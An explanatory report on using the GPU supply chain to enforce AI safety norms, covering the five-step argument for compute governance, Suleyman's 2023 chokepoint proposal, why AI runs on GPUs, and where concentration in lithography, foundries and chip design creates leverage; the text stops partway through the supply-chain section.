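# The GPU supply chain as a lever for enforcing AI safety norms

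## The argument for governing AI through its chips

Compute governance means controlling computing hardware to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems run on very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can design or make. Whoever decides where those chips go might therefore be able to hold AI developers to safety rules that they could otherwise ignore. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length academic treatment of the idea and credits Tim Hwang with drawing attention to it as early as 2018. By 2024, governments were already acting on part of the idea, most visibly through US limits on chip exports to China.

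### Basic terms

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have at a time, which is a large part of why policy researchers single out chips. AI work needs parallel compute, the capacity to carry out many arithmetic operations at the same time. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first built to draw images. "AI accelerator" is the wider term for any chip suited to AI arithmetic, including custom designs such as Google's TPU.

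To train a model, a developer exposes it to a huge body of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular systems have so many users that inference used most AI compute by 2024, in Sastry and colleagues' judgement. Large-scale training and inference both happen in data centres. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes these as large facilities that house thousands of specialised chips, along with servers and networking equipment.

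Researchers measure the computation used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, while 30,000 such chips, sharing the work without losses, would take 39 days. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the threshold. The largest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international expert assessment.

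A safety norm is a requirement on how people develop or use AI, whether it comes from a statute, a treaty or a voluntary standard. Some norms cover how a model is developed, such as a duty to test it for dangerous capabilities before release, while others cover how it is used, such as a ban on chatbots in election campaigns.

### Five steps

The case for enforcing safety norms through chips runs as follows.

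1. Advanced AI needs large amounts of parallel compute.
2. The supply of that compute passes through a few firms.
3. Control of chips can reach the conduct that safety norms address.
4. Someone able and willing to exercise that control exists, whether a state or a hardware vendor (a company that designs and sells AI accelerators, such as Nvidia or AMD).
5. The position lasts long enough to matter.

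If all five hold, the GPU supply chain can enforce safety norms on AI developers.

The claim that advanced AI needs so much compute is an engineering claim. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. It also cites scaling laws, the finding that a model gets predictably better at its training task as developers spend more compute on it. The claim fits frontier models, the most capable general systems of their day, better than AI as a whole. The specialised model AlphaFold 2 outperformed humans at predicting how proteins fold after a training run of fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

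Anyone can check the concentration of supply by counting firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures for both Nvidia and AMD, according to the USCC. Having few suppliers creates a chokepoint only if buyers cannot replace them quickly and want the product badly enough that a threat to withhold it would change what they do. There is little dispute that demand is strong. In a 2026 talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, described even the largest US technology companies as struggling to get the computing power they want.

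The claim that controlling chips makes it possible to control conduct is also an engineering claim, and a much less settled one. A chip seller sees an order and a delivery address, but a safety norm concerns what happens afterwards, inside a data centre or on a user's screen. To enforce the norm, the controller needs a way to detect breaches and something it can still take away after the chips have arrived. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman generally favour chip control but concede that it can do little to stop trained models from spreading, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip control may therefore affect how developers train the largest models but have almost no effect on what people do with copies of them.

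Whether anyone can and will use this lever depends partly on legal powers but mostly on motives, which cannot be determined by measuring chips or market shares. A government may prefer export revenue or a lead over rivals to safety rules that slow its own companies, and a vendor wants to sell chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to drop a ban on selling the company's H20 chip to China (Phenomenal World, 2025). This is good evidence that Nvidia resists losing a whole national market, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a safety condition that applied to every buyer and reduced its sales only slightly.

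Predicting how long governments will keep their leverage over chips requires judgments about engineering, markets and motives. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* predicted that China would not make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until the end of 2027, five years behind. Such forecasts depend partly on how governments use their control, because each refused sale gives the buyer a reason to pay for a substitute. This is why Sastry and colleagues count incentives for evasion and decoupling among the risks of compute governance. Governments must use their leverage to enforce anything, but using it heavily may shorten how long it lasts.

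The argument depends on all five steps, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated the five as independent, should give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. But the steps are not independent, as the link between use and duration shows, and most of them can be partly true. For example, if chip control reaches training but not use, the conclusion still holds for norms on training.

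This conclusion also concerns only what the supply chain can do, and Heim and colleagues stress that this doesn't settle whether it should be used that way. They warn that the same control could infringe civil liberties or entrench authoritarian governments, and they hold that some things are better left ungoverned.

### Suleyman's proposal of 2023

Suleyman made an early public statement of the argument in September 2023. He had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running a chatbot company, Inflection AI. He told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia's products were "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which the US could impose itself on everyone else in AI. He proposed that the US require every buyer of Nvidia chips to accept "at least the voluntary commitments — and more likely, more than that", according to *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*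 (Gordon, 2023).

Seven companies, including Inflection, made the commitments in July 2023. They promised to test models before releasing them, to invest in cybersecurity and to develop ways of showing when content is AI-generated. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said companies had a duty to make sure their products were safe before releasing them to the public. Eight more companies signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The pledges carried no sanction, and AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Suleyman's idea supplied a penalty of sorts, since a company that refused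 to sign would get no chips.

A signature, however, is weak evidence of how a buyer will behave. A buyer could sign, take delivery and then break its word, and the seller could respond only by refusing the next order. The commitments would also have had little bearing on most customers' work. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that where the commitments mentioned particular AI systems, they meant models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, and few of Nvidia's customers were building such models.

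Much would therefore have depended on what "more than that" covered. Suleyman gave some indication in another interview from the same period, 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, where he named three rules he wanted in law: audits of the size of a company's latest model, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching people to make biological or chemical weapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering. A condition on chip sales would enforce some of these rules much better than others. The size of a training run is closely tied to the number of chips a developer has, but weapons coaching can be detected only by testing the model, and electioneering happens in exchanges between a model and its users, long after the chips are sold.

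Suleyman was also an interested party. Ahire reported for Reuters that Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June from Nvidia and other firms, and Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that it was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December. His company had already accepted the minimum terms he wanted to impose on every buyer. This is a reason to ask how a signature requirement would affect newcomers, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

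Two weeks before the *Financial Times* interview, Suleyman and Bremmer had proposed that Washington and Beijing set up guardrails policed by a third party, with the monitoring methods of arms control applied to advanced chips and data centres. They cited the Cold War as a precedent, writing that the regulation of key chokepoints had helped to contain an arms race. In the interview, Suleyman proposed that the US alone set the terms for the whole world. Both proposals rely on the same hardware, but the joint regime would bind the two leading powers, while the unilateral one would leave the US to decide when its own developers had complied. Suleyman put the odds of US legislation at "very low", according to Gordon.

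### Denial, conditional supply and private conditions

Debate about chips and AI safety often mixes up three practices that work in different ways.

Denial means that a state withholds chips from a rival to limit the rival's power. US export controls on China are the main example. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said in 2023 that the aim was to choke China's military capacity, as Gordon reported. A Chinese laboratory could not regain its supply by testing its models more carefully, because the rule depended on the buyer's identity and location. Denial may still slow a reckless developer, but it slows a careful one equally and gives neither a reason to change.

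Under conditional supply, a state lets buyers have chips only while they meet a standard of conduct. Suleyman's proposal is one example, and requiring a licence to use very large amounts of compute is another. Sastry and colleagues discuss the licensing idea and the objections that it could keep out competitors, centralise power and let the largest companies capture their regulator. Conditional supply requires far more work from a government than denial does. Officials have to write the standard, find out whether buyers meet it, and convince those who comply that their chips will keep coming, since a buyer who expects to lose supply anyway gains nothing by complying.

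The condition need not concern safety. Pax Silica is a US initiative to strengthen supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. In an August commentary for GZERO Media (2026), Bremmer criticised its link to a wider choice between American and Chinese technology. He warned that many governments were already wary of depending too much on the United States. A country could meet a demand to choose sides without making any AI system safer.

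Private conditions are terms that a company sets itself, through its contracts or by turning customers away. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that large model providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google should forbid electioneering in their terms of service. This would be a private condition on the use of models, and a chip vendor could in principle write something similar into its sales contracts. Under his plan for Nvidia, by contrast, the company would have carried out a government's order. A state can bind every vendor under its jurisdiction at once, whereas a vendor that turns a customer away on safety grounds may lose the sale to a competitor.

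Sastry and colleagues count decision-makers at AI companies among the "policymakers" they address, along with lawmakers and standard-setting bodies, so their general case for using compute as a lever applies to companies as well as governments. But buyers have different protections under public and private control. A company that objects to a licensing rule can lobby the legislature or go to court, while its main remedy against a vendor's terms is to buy elsewhere, which becomes less useful as supply becomes more concentrated.

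## Why AI runs on GPUs

The claim that advanced AI needs large amounts of parallel compute is based on the arithmetic inside a neural network, the type of program behind almost all leading AI systems. That arithmetic consists of a great many simple steps, most of which can happen at the same time.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results to give a new list, which goes on to the next layer. A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights: say 1 and 2 for the first output, and 3 and 4 for the second. If the inputs are 5 and 7, the first output is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and the second is 3×5 + 4×7 = 43. Developers usually feed in many examples together. If another example has the inputs 6 and 8, its outputs are 22 and 50. The whole calculation is a multiplication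 of two grids of numbers, or matrices, with the weights on the left and one example in each column of the middle grid:

```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 43  50 |
```

Each of the four answers comes from one row of weights and one column of inputs. None depends on another, so four people could work them out at the same time. Real layers do the same thing with much larger matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2n³ operations. When n is 10,000, that comes to about 2 trillion operations for 100 million answers, and a separate worker could compute each answer.

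Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes matrix multiplication as a fundamental building block of several common types of layer. According to *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, a programmer's account of writing the code by hand, it makes up almost all the operations in training and running large models. The rest includes a simple function that each layer applies to its outputs one by one. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the model's error and also consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

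Some of the work has to happen in order. A layer cannot start until the previous layer has finished, and each weight update starts from the result of the last one. Adding chips therefore shortens a training run only up to a point, and chips that share a run have to exchange results constantly.

### CPUs and GPUs

The main chip in an ordinary computer is a central processing unit (CPU). Nvidia's programming guide explains that a CPU runs a few tens of threads, or sequences of instructions, at once and runs each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands of threads, each more slowly, and does far more work in total. CPU designers devote much of the chip to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to circuits that direct the flow of a program, while GPU designers devote more of it to arithmetic. GPU designers can do this because large groups of a GPU's units carry out the same instruction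 on different numbers, and so share the circuits that fetch and interpret it.

According to teaching notes from Oregon State University (2025), GPUs suit programs with regular data and control flow, while CPUs suit programs where both are irregular. A web browser has to respond to whatever its user does next, so it runs better on a CPU. Matrix multiplication suits a GPU because every step is set in advance and the same one is repeated billions of times.

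Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has 132 processing blocks called multiprocessors, which together contain 16,896 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia (2022). To multiply two large matrices, the software divides the grid of answers into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads, as Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* describes. Each group can then load the numbers it needs into a small memory inside its multiprocessor and reuse them many times.

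The H100 also has 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary core multiplies and adds individual numbers, while a matrix unit multiplies small blocks of matrices in a single operation. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on computing hardware, lists a peak of 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the chip's ordinary cores and 989 trillion for its matrix units. Most of the H100's value for AI therefore comes from circuits that do almost nothing but multiply matrices.

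### Memory and links between chips

The H100 can sustain 989 trillion operations a second only if data reaches its processor fast enough. That data comes from 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and, according to Nvidia, transfers 3.35 terabytes a second. At that speed, the chip must perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

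Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second instead of 989 trillion. According to a footnote in the datasheet, the higher figure assumes sparsity, a feature that saves work when a matrix contains zeros in a suitable pattern. Without it, the speed halves, so the lower figure applies to ordinary "dense" matrices.

According to an Nvidia tutorial (2023), a task with enough parallel work to fill the chip is probably limited by arithmetic if it needs more operations per byte than the chip's ratio, and by memory if it needs fewer. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. If each of the two inputs and the result crosses to or from memory once, at two bytes a number, the traffic is 6n² bytes. The task therefore needs n/3 operations per byte, which passes the H100's ratio of 295 when n is about 890, so only large matrices can keep the chip busy. Nvidia calls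 this comparison a simplified rule of thumb because it leaves out factors such as the chip's internal memories.

Chatbots are often limited by how fast chips can read memory rather than how fast they can do arithmetic. A language model produces text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and each token requires a pass through all the weights of a standard model. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100s. Reading all the weights takes those two chips about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds. If the chips served a single user, they would produce fewer than 50 tokens a second and their matrix units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Companies therefore answer many users together, so that each time a chip reads a weight, it can use that weight for all of them.

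The largest models also need fast links between chips. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights fills two terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, and training requires extra data on top of that. Nvidia's NVLink carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction between H100s, compared with 64 for PCIe, the standard connection inside computers. An H100 can read all of its own memory in about 0.02 seconds. Sending the same data to another H100 would take about 0.18 seconds over NVLink and 1.25 seconds over PCIe. Chips in a training run exchange data at every step, so slow links would leave them idle much of the time.

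Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, improves on the H100 in all these respects, though unevenly. The Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 connected Rubin chips.

| Per chip | H100 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations a second | 989 trillion | 4,000 trillion | 4.0 times |
| Dense 8-bit operations a second | 1,979 trillion | 17,500 trillion | 8.8 times |
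| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 times |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7 times |
| NVLink speed, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3 times |
| 16-bit operations per byte | 295 | 208 | |

Rubin's memory is faster than the H100's relative to its 16-bit arithmetic, but slower relative to its 8-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, Rubin can do about 910 operations for each byte its memory delivers, compared with about 590 for the H100. Nvidia put more of the improvement into less precise arithmetic, which developers can use where a model still works well enough with it. Memory remains difficult to speed up, and Nvidia has already lowered the speed it promised. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 terabytes a second when Nvidia presented the system in January 2026, about 15 per cent more than the company's later specification.

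### The length of a training run

These specifications make it possible to estimate how much hardware a frontier model requires. A training run might use 5×10²⁶ operations, five times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. No chip sustains its peak speed through a whole run, because it waits for memory, other chips and repairs. If an H100 averages 40 per cent of its peak, it performs about 3.96×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would then need 1.26×10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, to finish the run.

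With 100,000 H100s, the same run takes about 146 days if the cluster sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed, which depends heavily on the links between chips. At 30 per cent, the run would take 195 days. Nvidia rates each chip at a maximum of 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw up to 70 megawatts.

About 24,700 Rubin chips could finish the run in the same 146 days using 16-bit arithmetic, and fewer if the developer could do much of the work in 8 bits. Nvidia projects that training one type of very large model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as it would Blackwell GPUs, the previous generation. This is a vendor's forecast for a case it chose, but newer chips clearly reduce the number needed. A rule that counted chips but ignored their speed would therefore allow more computing power with every new generation.

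The estimate also shows why a developer cannot easily switch to CPUs. If each chip were 70 times slower, the developer would need 7 million of them to keep the same schedule, along with the buildings, electricity and links to connect them. Developers can spread some training over distant sites, but this does not reduce the number of operations required.

### From graphics to neural networks

Chip designers built the first GPUs for graphics, not neural networks. A computer game has to work out the colour of every point on a screen many times a second, using much the same calculation for each point. These calculations can run in parallel, and early GPUs had fixed circuits for them. By 2003, programmers could run their own code in some stages of the process, according to Nvidia's programming guide.

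Scientists soon noticed that they could use these chips for other calculations, but they had to express the calculations as graphics operations. Course slides from the University of Delaware describe programmers storing ordinary numbers in place of colours and using graphics commands for the arithmetic. The slides call this "basically hell", and many calculations could not be expressed this way at all.

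Nvidia removed most of that difficulty with CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs, which it introduced in 2006 and released in 2007. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, a 2008 article, explains the basic method. A programmer takes a loop whose steps do not depend on each other, such as one that computes the rows of a matrix product in turn, and gives each step its own thread. The code looks much like an ordinary C program, and it runs on a chip with any number of processors because CUDA assigns the threads to whatever hardware is present. A program could therefore run faster on Nvidia's next, larger chip without being rewritten.

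The same article reports that a program for reconstructing MRI scans ran 263 times faster on a GPU than a CPU program that did its steps one after another. That figure overstates the GPU's advantage over a well-written CPU program. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) makes a fairer comparison for neural networks, between a desktop graphics card, Nvidia's GTX 280, and a dual-core CPU running highly optimised matrix software. On the largest model in one set of tests, with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million training examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The GPU also cut the time to train a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

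In Raina and colleagues' tests, the GPU's advantage depended on matrix size. It reached about 70 times for models that used large matrices, but was only about 10 times for a design that required many small ones. Moving data was also a serious obstacle, because transfers between the computer's main memory and the GPU took most of the time when it multiplied a single pair of matrices. The researchers therefore kept all the weights on the GPU throughout training and brought in examples in large batches. Developers still organise training around the same constraint.

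Three years later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which was trained on GPUs to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights, and on test images its five best guesses missed the correct label 18.9 per cent of the time, considerably less often than those of earlier systems. AlexNet persuaded many researchers that large neural networks worked, and because it had needed GPUs, it also gave them a reason to buy GPUs.

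CPUs could do the same work, but at a much higher price. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats with a paper from the following year that solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Using GPUs brought the task within a university laboratory's budget.

### Software lock-in

As researchers adopted Nvidia's chips, they and Nvidia built a large body of software around them. Nvidia supplies libraries of ready-made routines, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural networks, and tunes them for each generation of its GPUs. Most developers write in a framework, a toolkit for building models, which calls these libraries for them.

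A developer who moves to another company's chip needs an equivalent for every layer of this software. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* notes that CUDA's method also suits CPUs with several cores, and cites a prototype that translated CUDA programs to run on them, so the method itself is not the obstacle. The difficulty is in the tuning. Hooker explains that programmers often optimise a kernel, a small routine that does one job such as multiplying matrices, so closely for one type of chip that it runs far less efficiently on another. Some chips also lack operations that others support, so a program may not run until someone rewrites part of it.

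Rewriting code takes time and skilled labour, and the cost per chip is higher for small buyers. A company that plans to buy 100,000 accelerators can pay engineers to adapt its code and spread the expense across all the chips, while a university group with a few dozen has little choice but to use what already works. Lock-in therefore gives Nvidia the most power over the customers least likely to be training frontier models.

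### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs, which pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel, could not train networks with many layers. Several groups built special parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but the projects did not last because there was no consumer market to pay for them. Meanwhile, AI researchers mostly worked with systems of logical rules, which suited the programming languages of the time.

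If hardware held back neural networks for decades, it may be holding back other approaches now. Hooker's evidence is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's chips, which both favour matrix multiplication. This is only one case, and nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten their rivals on more suitable hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

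The economics of chip development make the pattern hard to break. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it is profitable only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore build for methods that already have paying customers. Nvidia's H100 fits her account well because it has a "transformer engine" to speed up the transformer, the network design that most language models use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such hardware could lead the field to neglect alternatives like text diffusion.

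*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) accepts that hardware guides research but argues that researchers can guide hardware too. They can help create a market for designs that are not yet widely available by writing software for them. The transformer engine supports this argument as well as Hooker's, since the transformer became popular before Nvidia built circuits for it. However, the ideas that influence hardware in this way have mostly succeeded already, and Hooker is concerned with ideas that never get the chance to succeed.

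A new AI method would undermine the first step of the argument for chip control only if it performed as well as current methods without large-scale parallel arithmetic. Text diffusion models revise a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token, but they too consist mainly of matrix multiplications. Switching to them might change which accelerator was best, but developers would still need accelerators. Hooker points to the human brain, which runs on about as much energy as an electric shaver, as a reason to think that deep neural networks may not be the only way forward. The brain shows that intelligence can need far less energy, but it is itself massively parallel, and nobody knows how to build a comparable system from ordinary CPUs.

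### Custom chips and the word "ubiquitous"

People often call GPUs ubiquitous. This can mean that GPUs are everywhere, which would make them harder to control, or that all advanced AI runs on them, which would make controlling their supply a more effective way to control AI.

Gaming GPUs are poorly suited to training frontier models. The GTX 280 that Raina and colleagues used had one gigabyte of memory. Today's gaming cards have much more, but they generally lack high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other chips. They can run small models and train even smaller ones, but tying enough of them together to train a frontier model would be slow and wasteful. This limitation matters for enforcement because GPUs are so widespread. By 2008, Nvidia was already selling chips that ran CUDA in laptops, desktop computers and servers, and no government could hope to control the supply if any GPU would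 do for frontier training.

Not all advanced AI runs on GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs (tensor processing units). The core of a TPU is a grid of simple units that multiply and add. Each unit passes numbers to its neighbour, so the chip does not have to return to memory after every operation. The first version had 65,536 of these units and only ran trained models, while later versions also train them. Amazon's Trainium uses a similar grid, and the AI company Anthropic trains models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia itself now offers a separate product for inference, the Groq 3 LPX, to work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

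These companies have shown that frontier developers can do without the GPU and CUDA if they are willing to write or adopt other software. They still need what the GPU provides, though. TPUs and Trainium also combine many parallel matrix units with high-bandwidth memory and fast links between chips. Nvidia's H100 GPU is itself closer in purpose to a TPU than to the gaming cards it descends from. Of its 66 units that Nvidia calls texture processing clusters, only two can draw graphics.

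Large-scale AI, as developers now build it, requires parallel arithmetic, fast memory and fast links, but GPUs and CUDA dominate partly because of historical accident. A safety rule that applied only to "GPUs" would cover millions of gaming cards that hardly matter and miss the TPUs that Google uses to train some of the world's most capable models. A rule based on performance could cover every type of accelerator. Nvidia has less leverage than a government with such a rule, because a large customer that objected to Nvidia's terms could, with some effort, move its software to another company's chips.

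## Where the GPU supply chain has chokepoints

Frontier developers need accelerators with fast memory and fast links, so the firms that supply these may be able to set terms. A supplier's power depends on how easily a developer could get the same thing elsewhere, which varies greatly between stages of the chain.

### Four conditions

A stage of supply is a chokepoint if it meets four conditions:

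1. Few firms supply it.
2. Buyers have no close substitute.
3. A new supplier would need years to replace the existing ones.
4. A government has legal reach over those firms, so it can order them to refuse a customer and penalise them if they disobey.

A large market share satisfies only the first condition. A company that made 90 per cent of the world's cardboard boxes could still have no leverage, because a rival could set up a factory within months. The fourth condition is needed because a monopoly beyond the reach of any government could overcharge its customers, but no government could use it to enforce a law.

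A chip has to pass through every stage of production, so blocking one stage is enough to stop it. Blocking a stage requires every capable supplier at that stage to refuse, since the buyer will otherwise go to one that does not. A stage with one supplier in one country is therefore much easier to use as a chokepoint than a stage with three suppliers in two countries.

### Watching a network and cutting others off

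*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of how states gain this kind of power over private firms. It argues that the networks that carry money, data and goods around the world tend to grow unequally. New participants connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is cheaper or more useful, until most exchanges run through a few hubs. Companies build the hubs for commercial reasons, and governments later find they can use them for coercion.

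Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can exploit a network hub. In the panopticon effect, the state collects the information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to use that authority.

Banks use the messaging service SWIFT to arrange international transfers. As long as the United States and its allies agreed, they could use it both to gather information and to cut other states off. With the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut other states off. The United States was equally rich and powerful in both cases, so its wealth and power cannot explain the difference.

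Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only as a likely further case, and control over chips works differently from control over bank messages. A bank uses SWIFT for every transfer, so losing access disrupts its business at once. A chip passes through the factory only once, so if the manufacturer refuses further orders, the buyer can't expand but its existing chips keep working. Chip manufacturers are well placed to cut a developer off from new hardware, but they learn little about how it uses the hardware it already has. Cloud companies, which run the data centres, can monitor use much more closely, but a developer that one of them turns away can try another.

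Farrell and Newman argued against an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence usually runs both ways and that rival hubs appear over time. They held that established hubs resist change in the short to medium term, though they accepted that networks may change eventually. The chip industry offers some support for the older view. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia could not threaten to stop selling to all five without risking that revenue. A government that ordered Nvidia to stop would not lose the sales itself, so its threat would be more credible.

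### How the market is drawn

Nvidia's share of the GPU market can be 20 per cent or 92 per cent, depending on which chips are included. *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gave Intel 62 per cent, Nvidia 20 and AMD 18. Those figures include every graphics processor in a PC, and most of Intel's are modest circuits built into its CPUs. Intel still had 61 per cent by this measure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *PC GPU Shipments Increased 2.5% In Q3 2025*. For separate graphics cards in the same quarter, TechSpot reported 92 per cent for Nvidia, 7 for AMD and 1 for Intel. Both counts come from the same market researchers, and neither covers the chips developers use to train frontier models.

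Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. If three firms hold 85, 10 and 5 per cent of a market, the index is

85² + 10² + 5² = 7,225 + 100 + 25 = 7,350.

A monopoly has an index of 10,000, and ten equal firms have an index of 1,000. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Squaring market shares gives most of the weight to the largest firm, which accounts for 98 per cent of the index in this example.

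*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) estimated that the largest designer of high-end GPUs had 90 per cent of the market. It put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, at about 8,150. That estimate left out other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, put Nvidia's share of the whole AI chip market at about 70 per cent. With that share, the index would be about 4,900 if many small firms split the rest of the market and about 5,800 if one firm had it all.

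| What counts | Largest firm | Nvidia's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PC graphics processors, 2022 tally | Intel, 62% | 20% | 4,568 |
| Separate graphics cards, late 2025 | Nvidia, 92% | 92% | 8,514 |
| High-end GPUs, 2024 estimate | Nvidia, 90% | 90% | about 8,150 |
| All AI chips, 2025 estimate | Nvidia, about 70% | about 70% | 4,900 to 5,800 |

A safety regulator should count every chip that could help train a frontier model, including the TPUs that Google keeps for itself, so the last row is closest to what the regulator needs. A competition lawyer might leave those TPUs out, since no customer can buy them.

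Even in the right market, a high index does not prove that a chokepoint exists, because the index does not measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Aguirre estimated an index of about 4,600 for lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. That is far below the figure for high-end GPUs, yet a buyer could replace Nvidia much sooner than a foundry could replace ASML. The lithography estimate includes older types of machine, which Nikon and Canon also sell. ASML is the only seller of the most advanced type, so the index for that market is 10,000.

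### Lithography, production and packaging

To make a chip, a foundry coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with light-sensitive material and projects part of the circuit onto it, then repeats the process for each layer. Finer circuits generally require light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best machines of the previous type. The mirrors that focus this light are so flat that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest flaw would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high, according to Verfassungsblog.

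Nikon tried to develop EUV machines and gave up, and Canon fell even further behind, as Aguirre recounts. Canon has introduced a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but as of 2024 chipmakers had not yet adopted it commercially. ASML developed EUV in partnership with its main customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It also bought Cymer, which makes light sources, and nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. A challenger would have to design a machine and also find equivalent suppliers.

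TSMC uses ASML's machines to make chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others. Aguirre reports that it had nearly 90 per cent of the market for production below 7 nanometres in 2022. Its advanced processes, labelled 7 nanometres and below, brought in 79 per cent of its own wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. These labels name generations of technology and no longer measure the size of any one feature.

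AI chip designers show little sign of having moved away from TSMC since then. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong claims that every leading AI chip still passes through TSMC's factories. This is a slight exaggeration. Samsung makes the latest Groq chip, which Nvidia sells for inference, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026).

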